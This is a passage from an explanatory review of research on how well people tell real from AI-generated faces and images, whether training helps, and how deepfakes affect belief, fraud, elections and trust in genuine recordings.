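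Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, at Vanderbilt University, looked for the abilities that make some people better than others at telling real faces from AI-generated ones. *Domain-General Object Recognition Predicts Human Ability to Tell Real From AI-Generated Faces* (2026) reports that the best predictor was a general ability to distinguish objects that look alike. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* adds that intelligence, experience with AI and skill at recognizing faces did not predict success. People's scores remained stable when they took the test again. In other research, the same ability has predicted how well people find lung nodules in chest X-rays or identify cancerous blood cells.

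*Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, seems to conflict with this, because it found that super-recognizers have a small advantage. They scored 57.3%, against 50.7% for the other volunteers, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*. Perhaps skill with faces helps only the few people who have an extraordinary amount of it.

Super-recognizers' lead over a more typical sample was about twice their lead over the volunteers in the main comparison, because those volunteers were unusually motivated and able. The way viewers are recruited can by itself therefore shift the score of "ordinary" viewers by around eight points. Many of the experiments in the table relied on volunteers who wanted to test themselves.

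Högemann and colleagues also found that older people were less accurate, but found no clear effect of education, gender or experience with AI tools. Kim and Kim found a difference between the sexes only among older phone users. Among these users, women in their fifties scored 7.7 points lower than men of the same age, and women in their sixties scored 16 points lower. Computer users showed no such gap, though the sample included few older ones.

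#### Whether confidence is a good guide

More confident people were more accurate in Kim and Kim's experiment, with a correlation of 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers. Kim and Kim think lower confidence partly explains why older people did worse. However, participants rated their confidence after the test, so those who had struggled may have given lower ratings.

Confidence in individual answers is more useful, since a viewer might use it to decide when to check a picture. Tan and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. Accuracy rose from about 30% for answers rated two to 82% for answers rated seven. Participants could also answer "unsure", but did so only 5% of the time.

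Högemann and colleagues found a weaker link between confidence and accuracy, and it was reversed for one generator. They calculated how often a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one, where 50% would mean that confidence didn't predict accuracy. The figure was 57% overall and between 63% and 69% for four of the generators, but 42% for FLUX.1-dev. People tended to be more confident when FLUX.1-dev images fooled them, as Miller and colleagues' participants were with StyleGAN2 faces. Confidence seems to be a reasonable guide to accuracy when an image contains errors that people know how to recognize, but a bad one for the convincing fakes that matter most.

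People also tend to underestimate how hard it is to spot synthetic images until they try it. ConnectSafely's *AI or Not?* reports a survey that used Roca and colleagues' quiz. Before taking the quiz, 46% of people said the task was hard, and 91% said so afterwards.

### What five minutes of training can do

Gray and colleagues tested a training course of about five minutes on 664 people, including 283 super-recognizers. Trainees first saw six faces from StyleGAN3, each with a note about an error, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or a strange join between hair and forehead. They then judged ten faces, learning after each one whether they were right, and saw the six examples again. The test followed immediately.

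In one version of the test, people saw 160 faces one at a time, half of them synthetic. In another, separate groups had to pick the synthetic face from a pair.

| Viewers | Training | Synthetic faces recognized | d′ | c | Correct choices from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | None | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 42% |
| Typical | Five minutes | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% |
| Super-recognizers | None | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 54% |
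| Super-recognizers | Five minutes | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% |

Part of the gain from training that typical viewers show in the first column of results came from answering "synthetic" more often, so that column makes training look more effective than it was. Their average d′ and c imply that they judged about 46% of the real faces synthetic without training and 51% with it. Their overall accuracy therefore rose by only about eight points, from roughly 42% to 50%. Accuracy in choosing between paired faces, which a bias towards either answer cannot affect, rose by a similar six points. Training stopped typical viewers from systematically mistaking synthetic faces for real ones, but they still did no better than guessing.

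Super-recognizers benefited more usefully than others, catching many more synthetic faces without rejecting more real ones. Gray and colleagues expected that if super-recognizers' advantage came from spotting errors, training on errors would help them less than it helped others. It helped them about as much, so their advantage probably comes from something else.

The experiment cannot show which part of the training worked. Trainees learned about errors and practiced with feedback, and they then spent about twice as long on each face as typical viewers did (3.0 seconds versus 1.6). People told only to slow down might also have improved. The trained and untrained viewers were also different people, so the experiment did not measure whether any individual's score rose after training.

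*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* describes an experiment that did measure the same people before and after. It randomly assigned 184 participants to a training group or a control group. The training group's accuracy rose by 3.7 points, to 2.8 points above the control group's. Trainees got better at recognizing synthetic faces but worse at recognizing real ones, which again suggests they had partly just become more suspicious.

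Feedback may be the most valuable part of training. In Nightingale and Farid's study, participants who saw examples of errors and were told after each answer whether it was right were about ten percentage points more accurate than untrained participants. Practice without feedback seems to help little. Tan and colleagues' participants scored 63% on their first five images and 64% on their last five.

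Across studies, Diel and colleagues found that accuracy averaged 65% when people had some form of help, compared with 55.5% overall. That help included AI support and videos that exaggerated the errors, so training alone may achieve less. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes reviewed attempts to improve detection and describe the results as mixed.

#### Tips for readers of the news

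Social media companies are more likely to offer people a few tips than a course with feedback. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) reports a test of such tips with 1,012 people in the United States. One group read three tips on what to look for in synthetic images: abnormal details, garbled text, and a sharp foreground against a blurry background. Another read general advice about false news, such as being sceptical of sensational claims, and a third read nothing. Everyone then rated 40 headlines from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Half were true and had real photographs, and half were false and had synthetic images.

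| Tips | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.55 |
| General | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.58 |
| About synthetic images | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.78 |

The tips about synthetic images lowered belief in false headlines by 0.73 points, but also in true ones by 0.50. About two thirds of the drop for false headlines was therefore a general loss of belief. The remaining third was an improvement in telling true from false, which the general advice did not produce. People who had read the specific tips also spent about 12.3 seconds on each headline, compared with 10.3 for those who had read no advice.

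These results concern belief in a headline, so they do not directly measure whether people noticed that the image was synthetic. Someone could doubt a headline because the story was implausible. But people who remembered the tips better were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, as one would expect if they were using them. (People with good memories may also be better at the task for other reasons.)

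### Whether cues carry over to new generators

Teaching people to spot particular errors is useful only while generators keep making them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their tips may soon be out of date, since some generators could already write coherent text. Even in their experiment, only half of the synthetic images had any of the three features people had learned to look for.

In Högemann and colleagues' experiment, participants gave different reasons for their suspicions when images lacked familiar errors. For most generators, they pointed to impossible reflections, shadows at conflicting angles or distorted buildings. Only 35 of the 511 comments were about FLUX.1-dev, and these rarely mentioned such flaws. Instead, people wrote that the lines were too perfect, that everything was too neatly arranged, or that the picture made them uncomfortable. Participants still accepted 71%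 of FLUX.1-dev images as real. Treating images that look "too perfect" as fake is also risky, because many professional photographs look that way.

A cue that exposes one generator's images can work poorly on another's, even when both generators are in use at the same time. Tan and colleagues found that participants caught nearly every image from Qwen-Image-Plus but missed half of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image, although both generators were given the same descriptions. The cues that gave away the Qwen images were evidently absent or much fainter in the Gemini images. Someone who practised only on Qwen-Image-Plus would score very well and could become badly overconfident.

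A direct test would be to train people on images from one generator and then test them on images from a newer one. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3 for both training and testing, so the gains they found are probably close to the best that such a course could achieve. Untrained super-recognizers beat chance on StyleGAN2 faces in Dunn and colleagues' experiment but not on StyleGAN3 faces in Gray and colleagues' experiment. This hints that skill with one generator may not carry over to a newer one, though the two sets of faces may have differed in other ways.

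General visual ability may carry over to new image generators better than knowledge of particular errors does. Gauthier reports that skill at object recognition also predicts how well people judge faces from ChatGPT-4o, which works differently from the GANs used in most face experiments. Testing for this skill would help an employer choose people to check pictures. But Gauthier describes it as a stable trait, so there is no reason to think a short course could give it to others.

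## Whether poor detection makes deepfakes dangerous

Even after training, people will miss many convincing fakes, but a missed fake does harm only if somebody believes what it shows and acts on it, for example by changing a vote or sending money. People also believe false stories that come without pictures, so some of the harm would happen without deepfakes. Those who are alarmed and those who are sceptical both have good evidence, but mostly about different harms. Those who are alarmed point to experiments in which realistic pictures were associated with greater belief in false stories, and to companies that have lost millions after deepfake video calls. Sceptics reply that lying was already easy and that persuading people is hard.

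### Whether realistic pictures make false stories more believable

*People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025) measured how the look of a picture relates to belief in the story attached to it. The researchers took 20 photograph-like pictures from a Reddit forum for Midjourney users and wrote a false headline to match each. Another 20 headlines were true and had real photographs. The stories were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. The researchers avoided politics and health, on which many people already have firm opinions.

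The 212 participants, all U.S. residents, first rated how realistic and how surprising each picture was. They then saw its headline and rated how much evidence the picture gave for the headline. In a separate round, they saw all 40 pairs of pictures and headlines again and rated how strongly they believed each headline, from 0 to 10. False headlines averaged 4.14 and true ones 4.81, so people barely told them apart.

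Participants believed a false headline more when its picture looked realistic to them, by 0.36 points for each extra point of realism. Belief was also 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence strength, so it would be about two points higher for a picture that scored three points higher on both. Belief did not depend on how surprising the picture was.

These are only associations, because the researchers did not vary the realism of any picture. Someone who thinks a flood is likely may find both the picture and the headline convincing. Participants also never rated their initial belief in a headline without its picture, so the experiment can't show how much the pictures affected that belief.

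The researchers then told participants which headlines were false, and average belief in those headlines fell to 2.13. A picture's realism no longer predicted belief after the correction. The drop may slightly overstate how well corrections work, because the researchers asked participants to answer based on what they had just read.

Rating the pictures first may also have helped slightly. A separate group of 150 people who went straight to the headlines believed the false ones a little more (4.41) and the true ones about as much (4.78). If this holds up, rating pictures first works better than the tips that Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu tested, which lowered belief in true headlines too. But the difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers call it preliminary.

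A video experiment gives better evidence that realism itself affects belief, because it varied the realism. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) filmed an actor giving a lesson about viruses such as measles and Zika. They randomly assigned 365 Americans to watch the original or a version with a deepfaked face, a synthetic voice, or both. Deepfake artifacts lowered people's ratings of how accurate, authentic and believable the message was, although people learned roughly as much from it. In their other experiments, a ghosting effect made without AI also lowered credibility, so viewers may simply mark down videos that look bad.

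This penalty will disappear as generators improve and stop producing the artifacts. A deepfake would then be as credible as an ordinary recording, but there is no reason to expect it to be more credible.

A team at Utah Valley University compared the effects of real videos and deepfakes on viewers, TechBuzz News (2026) reports. They filmed two researchers reading the same script, then used cheap software on an old laptop to replace one person's face and voice with the other's. The 632 participants said how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative, watched a real or deepfake video arguing for or against it, and then voted again. The real videos and the deepfakes did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's votes. Viewers rated the deepfaked speakers at least as trustworthy, knowledgeable and persuasive as the real ones.

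Nearly 60% of those who saw a deepfake called it real, 16% called it fake, and the remaining quarter or so were presumably unsure. TechBuzz warned that a viewer has "roughly an 84% chance" of believing a deepfake, but it reached that figure by counting the unsure viewers as believers.

The initiative did not exist, so nobody had a prior opinion to overcome, and a real speaker could have made the same argument. Being fake therefore seems to have made the deepfake little less persuasive, but the experiment does not show that it made the deepfake more persuasive.

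### Fraud that needs only one victim

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, telling him to carry out a secret transaction. According to the South China Morning Post, he then joined a video conference with what he thought were the chief financial officer and other representatives, and received instructions to make 15 transfers to five bank accounts. The transfers totalled HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that police learned of the fraud on 29 January. Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong* quotes the company as confirming that "fake voices and images were used" and that none of its internal systems were compromised.

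The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, according to Fortune (2024). Levine's truth default theory holds that people rarely become suspicious, but here the video call seems to have reassured someone who already was. People have long used calls to check suspicious messages because a familiar face and voice were hard to forge. A forged email can make the same request as a deepfake, but a deepfake can also fake the call used to check it.

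Fraudsters can also try many targets. Suppose that each of 100 people has a 95% chance of spotting a fake, well above the average in experiments, and that one person's success doesn't affect another's. The chance that all of them spot it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance that it fools at least one person is about 99.4%. If each person had a 99% chance of spotting it, the chance that it fools at least one would still be about 63%.

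Real targets are not fully independent. Colleagues who have had the same training, or who see the same flaw, tend to catch or miss a fake together, which lowers the chance that it fools at least one of them. The average number fooled is still five in every 100.

A recent case shows this approach on a large scale. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three people over an alleged $129 million fraud. They were arrested between June and September and held in Spain and the UK. Extradition requests were pending, so no court has yet tested the allegations.

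ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes how a group allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, including hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. The group's alleged method was to email an employee, often in accounting, in the chief executive's name and ask for help with a confidential deal. They then used AI in a phone or video call to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes the face. Finally, they referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, who said where to send the money.

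The story around the fake mattered as much as the fake. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa) notes that the lawyer's handwritten script included an answer for employees who asked whether anyone else had signed a nondisclosure agreement. They were to be told that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. An employee who believed this would have felt unable to ask a colleague. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another case involving a false lawyer, in which Fideuram, the private bank of Intesa Sanpaolo, lost nearly €100 million. The bank's chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer, so seniority is evidently little protection.

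One of the American group's attempts failed even though the deception worked. Brinsa reports that an employee of a New York investment bank authorized a payment, but that the back office stopped it. The group was seeking about $2.85 million.

A check like this can prevent more losses than better detection. If 5% of targets fall for the fake and a second check stops nine in ten of the payments they approve, each target has a 0.5% chance of losing money. With 100 targets, the second check lowers the chance that at least one loses money from 99.4% to about 39%. Halving the share of people who fall for the fake, without a second check, would lower it only to about 92%. The second check has to be independent of the call, because a manager who approves a payment based on the same fake call adds no protection.

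### The argument that deception was already cheap

*Misinformation Reloaded?* (Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, 2023) argues the sceptical case that a shortage of false material never limited its influence. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot tend to seek it out, so most of any extra supply will go unread. Greater realism should not add much influence either, because people who spread falsehoods already succeed with crude methods, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph.

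Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar view after examining 78 election deepfakes from 2024. In half of the cases nobody had meant to deceive, and the researchers judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Their list of cases doesn't measure how many people each fake convinced, so it can't establish that "cheap fakes", made without AI, are equally effective, although one reader's comment on their essay says it does.

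Experiments can compare deepfakes with other fake media more directly by presenting the same lie in different formats. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports an experiment from autumn 2020 that used an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination. The researchers made the deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. A nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans viewed a Facebook-style news feed. Some people's feeds included the scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip or a written story, while others included an attack ad or no fake at all.

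The video deceived 42% of people, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people feel more negative towards Warren, but not significantly more than the attack ad did. These figures suggest that the video format added almost nothing, although it is still worrying how easily people believed false stories in all three formats.

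In a second task, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21% correctly identified a clip of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% correctly identified one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. The clips differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that anyone trying to start a scandal faces a trade-off, because people are less likely to believe a more shocking event. People can also check a president's resignation against the rest of the news, as they could with Trump's arrest in the 2023 pictures. The trade-off does not protect an accounts department, where the most useful fake for a fraudster shows an executive making a routine request.

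Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to use online tools to quickly make deepfakes of two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, in invented scandals. Each of the 443 participants saw one false story between two true ones and said whether they remembered the events. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% falsely remembered the invented scandal after reading a text version, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a better deepfake made with a paid service.

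These figures seem to favour deepfakes, but other results were less clear. The paid-service deepfake of Harris reduced willingness to vote for him by 23%, while an audio-only version reduced it by 31%. The paper's abstract, however, puts the largest drop at 20%. The deepfakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Murphy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. That conclusion is fair, but the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage because its 443 participants were divided among several formats and two stories.

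When the researchers asked directly, more than three quarters of participants identified the false story, although a third also rejected a true one. The experiment is another example of people noticing more when asked to look.

The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* covers 22 studies published up to April 2024, only six of which compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation. Two found that deepfakes created no more false memories than text, and another two found that people considered deepfakes no more credible than text. The remaining two found that deepfakes were more credible and more vivid.

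The four studies that found no advantage came from two groups of researchers, one of which overlaps with the review team. Only four of the 20 experimental studies reported checking that their deepfakes were convincing, so some results may reflect poor fakes. None of the 22 studies followed up with participants later or measured real behaviour such as voting. The reviewers are right that people are more alarmed than the evidence justifies, but these gaps also make it hard to conclude that deepfakes are harmless.

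A larger and more recent experiment found that video did have an advantage over text. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fabricated evidence that a politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos damaged the politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for them, while text-only versions did not. But it made no difference whether the video was produced with AI or conventional editing.

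Dan therefore disagrees with Barari and colleagues about whether video is worse than text, but supports the sceptics' claim that AI adds little to a video's effect. AI clearly lets more people make fake videos, though. Conventional editing takes some skill and suitable footage, whereas a first-year student made a deepfake without special training, and the Utah team made theirs in a weekend. Whether this leads to more harm depends on whether a shortage of fake videos was holding anyone back, which Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt.

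### Evidence from the 2026 US midterms

Most of these experiments used deepfakes from 2024 or earlier. The November 2026 midterms exposed the public to newer ones on a much larger scale. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent in the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total of about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were responsible for 90% of the ads.

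By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted more than 220 AI-generated political ads, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of the ads they tracked did not disclose their use of AI, because state laws differ. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, cites a report that found no disclosure in more than 70% of AI campaign videos.

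Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports no sign that undisclosed deepfakes could easily decide elections, although these conditions should have shown it if they could. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most often, won his Senate race in Texas.

However, an election has no control group. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and Republican losses up and down the ballot may have had nothing to do with AI. The results are evidence against a very large effect, but they cannot rule out a shift of about a point, which would be enough to decide a close race.

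Deepfakes in campaign ads are also fairly easy to resist, because viewers know that an ad is trying to influence them, and many know which side paid for it. An anonymous clip that looks like a leak, posted the night before a vote, comes with no such warning. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that some experts also worry that voters will begin to doubt real footage.

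### How the danger depends on the type of harm

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides comparing deepfakes with different things. People alarmed by deepfakes compare a convincing fake with a poor one, or with no fake at all, and conclude that realism matters. Sceptics compare a deepfake with the same lie in another format, and usually find little difference. Both can be right, and the more useful comparison depends on the type of harm.

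Those who are alarmed about deepfakes have the better case on targeted fraud. The average person's ability to spot a fake matters little when a criminal can approach thousands of people and needs only a few to pay. Comparisons with text are also misleading here, because fraudsters use a deepfake to pass the check that a suspicious email would prompt. The training experiments suggest that courses will not solve this problem. Companies can do more by requiring employees to call back on a number they already have, and by having someone who was not on the call approve large payments.

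For mass persuasion, the sceptics have the better case so far. To change a result, a fake usually has to reach many people, convince them, and then change what they do. Suppose a false scandal reaches a tenth of voters, deceives 42% of them, as the Warren video did, and leads one in twenty of those deceived to change their vote. It would change about 0.2% of votes. If Barari and colleagues are right, a written story that reached as many people would have the same effect. In a national race, opponents and journalists also have a strong reason to expose the fake. The risk is probably higher in local elections, where few people check facts and a few hundred votes can matter.

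The danger from deepfakes is harder to judge in fast-moving emergencies, because there is so little evidence about them. The usual defences against a false story take time. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a correction cut belief by about half, but it came soon after the headline and reached every participant. During an attack or a natural disaster, people may have to act before anyone can check a video or compare it with news coverage. TechBuzz mentions a synthetic video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to order his soldiers to surrender. As with fraud, a fake like this could do serious damage if just a few people in key positions believed it for an hour. The speed of an official denial may therefore matter more than the public's skill at spotting fakes.

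Sexual deepfakes can injure people without deceiving anyone. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* notes that they can damage a person's reputation even after people have identified them as fake, because a realistic image of someone in a sexual situation is itself humiliating. PsyPost reports that political deepfakes can also harm reputations when viewers know they are fake. Comparing how many people believe a video with how many believe a text measures almost none of this harm. It also wouldn't help much if every viewer could recognize the picture as synthetic, because the person shown never agreed to it and others could still share it. Victims need websites to remove the pictures quickly and developers to stop their generators from producing them.

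## The view that doubt about real pictures is the greater harm

Deepfakes can also do harm by making people doubt genuine recordings. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) called one form of this the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can escape blame by claiming that the recording is fake. Better generators make this excuse more plausible even if nobody uses them to deceive.

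The argument that doubt about real pictures does more harm than deception is that a successful deepfake makes people believe one false thing, whereas general distrust weakens every genuine photograph and recording as evidence. People also turn to recordings when witnesses disagree, so distrust most hurts those with little other evidence, such as a bystander who has filmed the police. And anyone can call a video fake in one sentence, while an expert may need several weeks to show that it is genuine. *Deep Fakes* discusses "alibi services" that would log a client's whole life so that the client could disprove a fake, but the client would give up a great deal of privacy.

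Politicians were trying to discredit real pictures as fake before image generators were widely available. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, cite Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, who tried to discredit photographs of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by saying he had seen fake ones. They also mention Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup. Lawyers have made similar arguments in court. The wiki article *Liar's dividend* lists Tesla's lawyers, who argued that recordings of Elon Musk talking about self-driving cars might be deepfakes, and a lawyer for Guy Reffitt, a defendant in the Capitol riot cases, who suggested that AI might have generated the evidence.

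### A real video that police took for a deepfake

People can wrongly doubt a real video even when nobody is lying about it. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania arrested a woman they accused of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off the squad. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) report in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* that forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation in the video. The arresting officer told a reporter that he had relied on his "naked eye" to decide it was fake. Two months after the story made the news, prosecutors admitted that they could not prove the deepfake claim.

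The officer had no apparent motive to lie. He knew that deepfakes existed and mistook a real video for one. The mistake harmed the supposed forger, a kind of victim that the idea of the liar's dividend doesn't cover.

### Whether politicians gain by calling a scandal fake

Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript.

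Some participants then read a false denial that the researchers had written for the politician. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days. Another tried to rally the politician's supporters by blaming political opponents. A control group saw no response. Everyone then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with the control group.

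| Denial | Date | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing uncertainty | February 2021 | +0.19 | No clear effect |
| Blaming opponents | February 2021 | +0.15 | No clear effect |
| Stressing uncertainty | November 2022 | +0.24 | No clear effect |
| Blaming opponents | November 2022 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

When people read about a scandal in text, denials had a large effect for a single short statement. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw either denial. Even people from the opposing party became more favourable after a denial.

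For deepfakes, though, the video column matters more, and three of its four results show no clear benefit. A reader of a news story has only the reporter's word for what happened, so a denial can create doubt even without AI. People who had watched the politician say the words were much harder to convince otherwise. The wording may explain part of the gap, because the politician had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake in the video groups but only had to deny the story in the text groups.

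Schiff and colleagues suggest that the one positive video result may reflect growing awareness of deepfakes, since the share of people who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But greater awareness should have helped the denial that stressed uncertainty at least as much, and that denial still failed. Their other suggestion, that partisan feeling ran high just after the 2022 elections, fits the results better. Both experiments took place before realistic video generators reached the public, so the result could differ now. None of the five experiments used a still photograph.

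Another of the experiments, with 2,996 people, compared a claim of misinformation with two older responses to a scandal reported in text, an apology and a plain denial. The claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did, but by only 0.06 more than the denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Claiming misinformation may therefore gain liars little more than plain denial always could, although Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may themselves work better now that people expect fakes.

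There is also little sign that one false claim leads to general distrust. The denials did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, though only 23–33% of the control groups trusted the media to begin with. The denials had mixed effects on belief in the scandal itself. In the last experiment, which used the clearest question, the share of people who believed the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. According to a summary by Cambridge Core, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gains in a further experiment.

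### How often a suspicion is correct

The argument from numbers is stronger when fakes are rare. Suppose that 5% of the pictures in a feed are synthetic, and that a viewer correctly judges 70% of the synthetic pictures and 70% of the real ones. Of every 1,000 pictures, 50 are synthetic, and the viewer identifies 35 of them. The other 950 are real, and the viewer wrongly calls 285 of them synthetic. The viewer therefore suspects 320 pictures and is right about 35 of them, or about 11%.

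| Per 1,000 pictures | 5% synthetic | 50% synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures called synthetic | 35 | 350 |
| Real pictures called synthetic | 285 | 150 |
| Share of suspicions that are correct | 11% | 70% |
| Mistakes by the viewer | 300 | 300 |
| Mistakes by someone who trusts every picture | 50 | 500 |

The viewer is equally skilled in both feeds, but in the first, someone who accepted every picture would make a sixth as many mistakes as this viewer. Acting on suspicion there catches 35 fakes but wrongly rejects 285 real photographs, so it reduces overall harm only if accepting a fake does more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting a real picture. In the second feed, acting on suspicion reduces overall harm even if accepting a fake does only half as much harm as rejecting a real picture.

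Das reports that viewers catch 54% of synthetic pictures from recent models. If the viewer caught only that share and still called 30% of real photographs synthetic, only about 9% of the pictures they suspected in the first feed would be synthetic.

These figures assume that the viewer judges every picture, as in the common advice to question everything you see. People who follow Levine's truth default while scrolling will wrongly reject far fewer than 285 real pictures.

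That advice has a drawback even when people check their suspicions before acting on them, because checking takes time. If each check took one minute, the viewer in the first feed would spend more than five hours on 320 pictures to confirm 35 fakes. Cuihua Shen, who studies online misinformation at the University of California, Davis, argues in a 2026 article from the university that believing what we see used to save mental effort. She says making scepticism the default is inefficient because it leaves each person to deal with a systemic problem. She compares synthetic misinformation to pollution in a shared reservoir, where a few bad actors spoil the water for everyone.

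Shen would prefer platforms and governments to do more of the work. This makes sense for checking, since a platform can check a picture once for all its users. But it also gives them the power to declare a real picture fake. Since 2019, Singapore has penalized the sharing of content deemed false, and critics say ministers can use the law to silence them.

#### Which real pictures draw suspicion

The calculation also gives every real picture the same chance of arousing suspicion, but *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images* found that this chance varies. In this experiment, 255 people saw pairs of pictures of cars or buildings, one real and one synthetic, and had to pick the synthetic one quickly. They were right 91% of the time when the synthetic picture showed something futuristic and the real one something ordinary, but only 55% of the time when the real picture was the futuristic one. People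 seem to have taken strangeness as a sign of AI.

This is a problem for photojournalism because pictures that matter as news often show something unusual, so they probably attract more false suspicion than holiday snaps do. For example, the photograph that Roca and colleagues' players misjudged most often shows a helicopter whose rotor blades appear motionless.

### What suspicion does to a genuine picture

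Ternovski and colleagues tested whether talk of deepfakes makes people doubt real video. In the first of two experiments in 2020, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The 1,396 participants saw either the real video or a version with a swapped face. Half of them also saw a warning above the video that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which could make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not say whether this video was fake.

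Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised agreement by 0.50 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. A helpful warning would have raised it more for the deepfake, though the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. In signal detection terms, the warning changed people's response bias but had no detectable effect on their sensitivity.

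The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that he was a Republican, so the clip was likely to surprise them. A warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered by 14.1 percentage points the share who accepted that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, even though the clip showed him doing so.

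Few warnings in daily life appear directly above a video, and a warning's effect may fade within hours. But people hear about deepfakes far more often now than in 2020. Ternovski and colleagues also caution that they tested only one alarming message, and that other ways of informing people might work better.

#### Photographs on a company website

Suspicion of a picture may also spread to whatever it accompanies. In August 2026 Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites, published an experiment with 77 US adults. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an article written by AI, participants saw six versions of an invented consulting firm's homepage for ten seconds each. Only the main image differed. Three images came from photo libraries and three from ChatGPT Images 2.0, and nobody told the participants which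 was which.

Average ratings of trust and professionalism were about the same for AI-generated pictures and real photographs. But people who suspected that a picture was AI-generated rated the whole site worse, even when the picture was a real photograph. One of them dismissed a photograph of real people as "fake/AI generated" when the researchers had asked only about trust in the company.

This finding is weak evidence. Nielsen Norman Group did not test it for statistical significance or say how many people became suspicious, and most participants showed little interest in whether the pictures were AI-generated. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who already finds a website slick and untrustworthy may call its photograph fake as one more complaint.

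An experiment that assigns the suspicion at random avoids this problem. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) did this with 817 US adults, who rated real and synthetic professional-looking portraits. The researchers described some portraits of each kind as AI-generated. This description lowered perceived quality, even though participants rated the synthetic portraits higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people.

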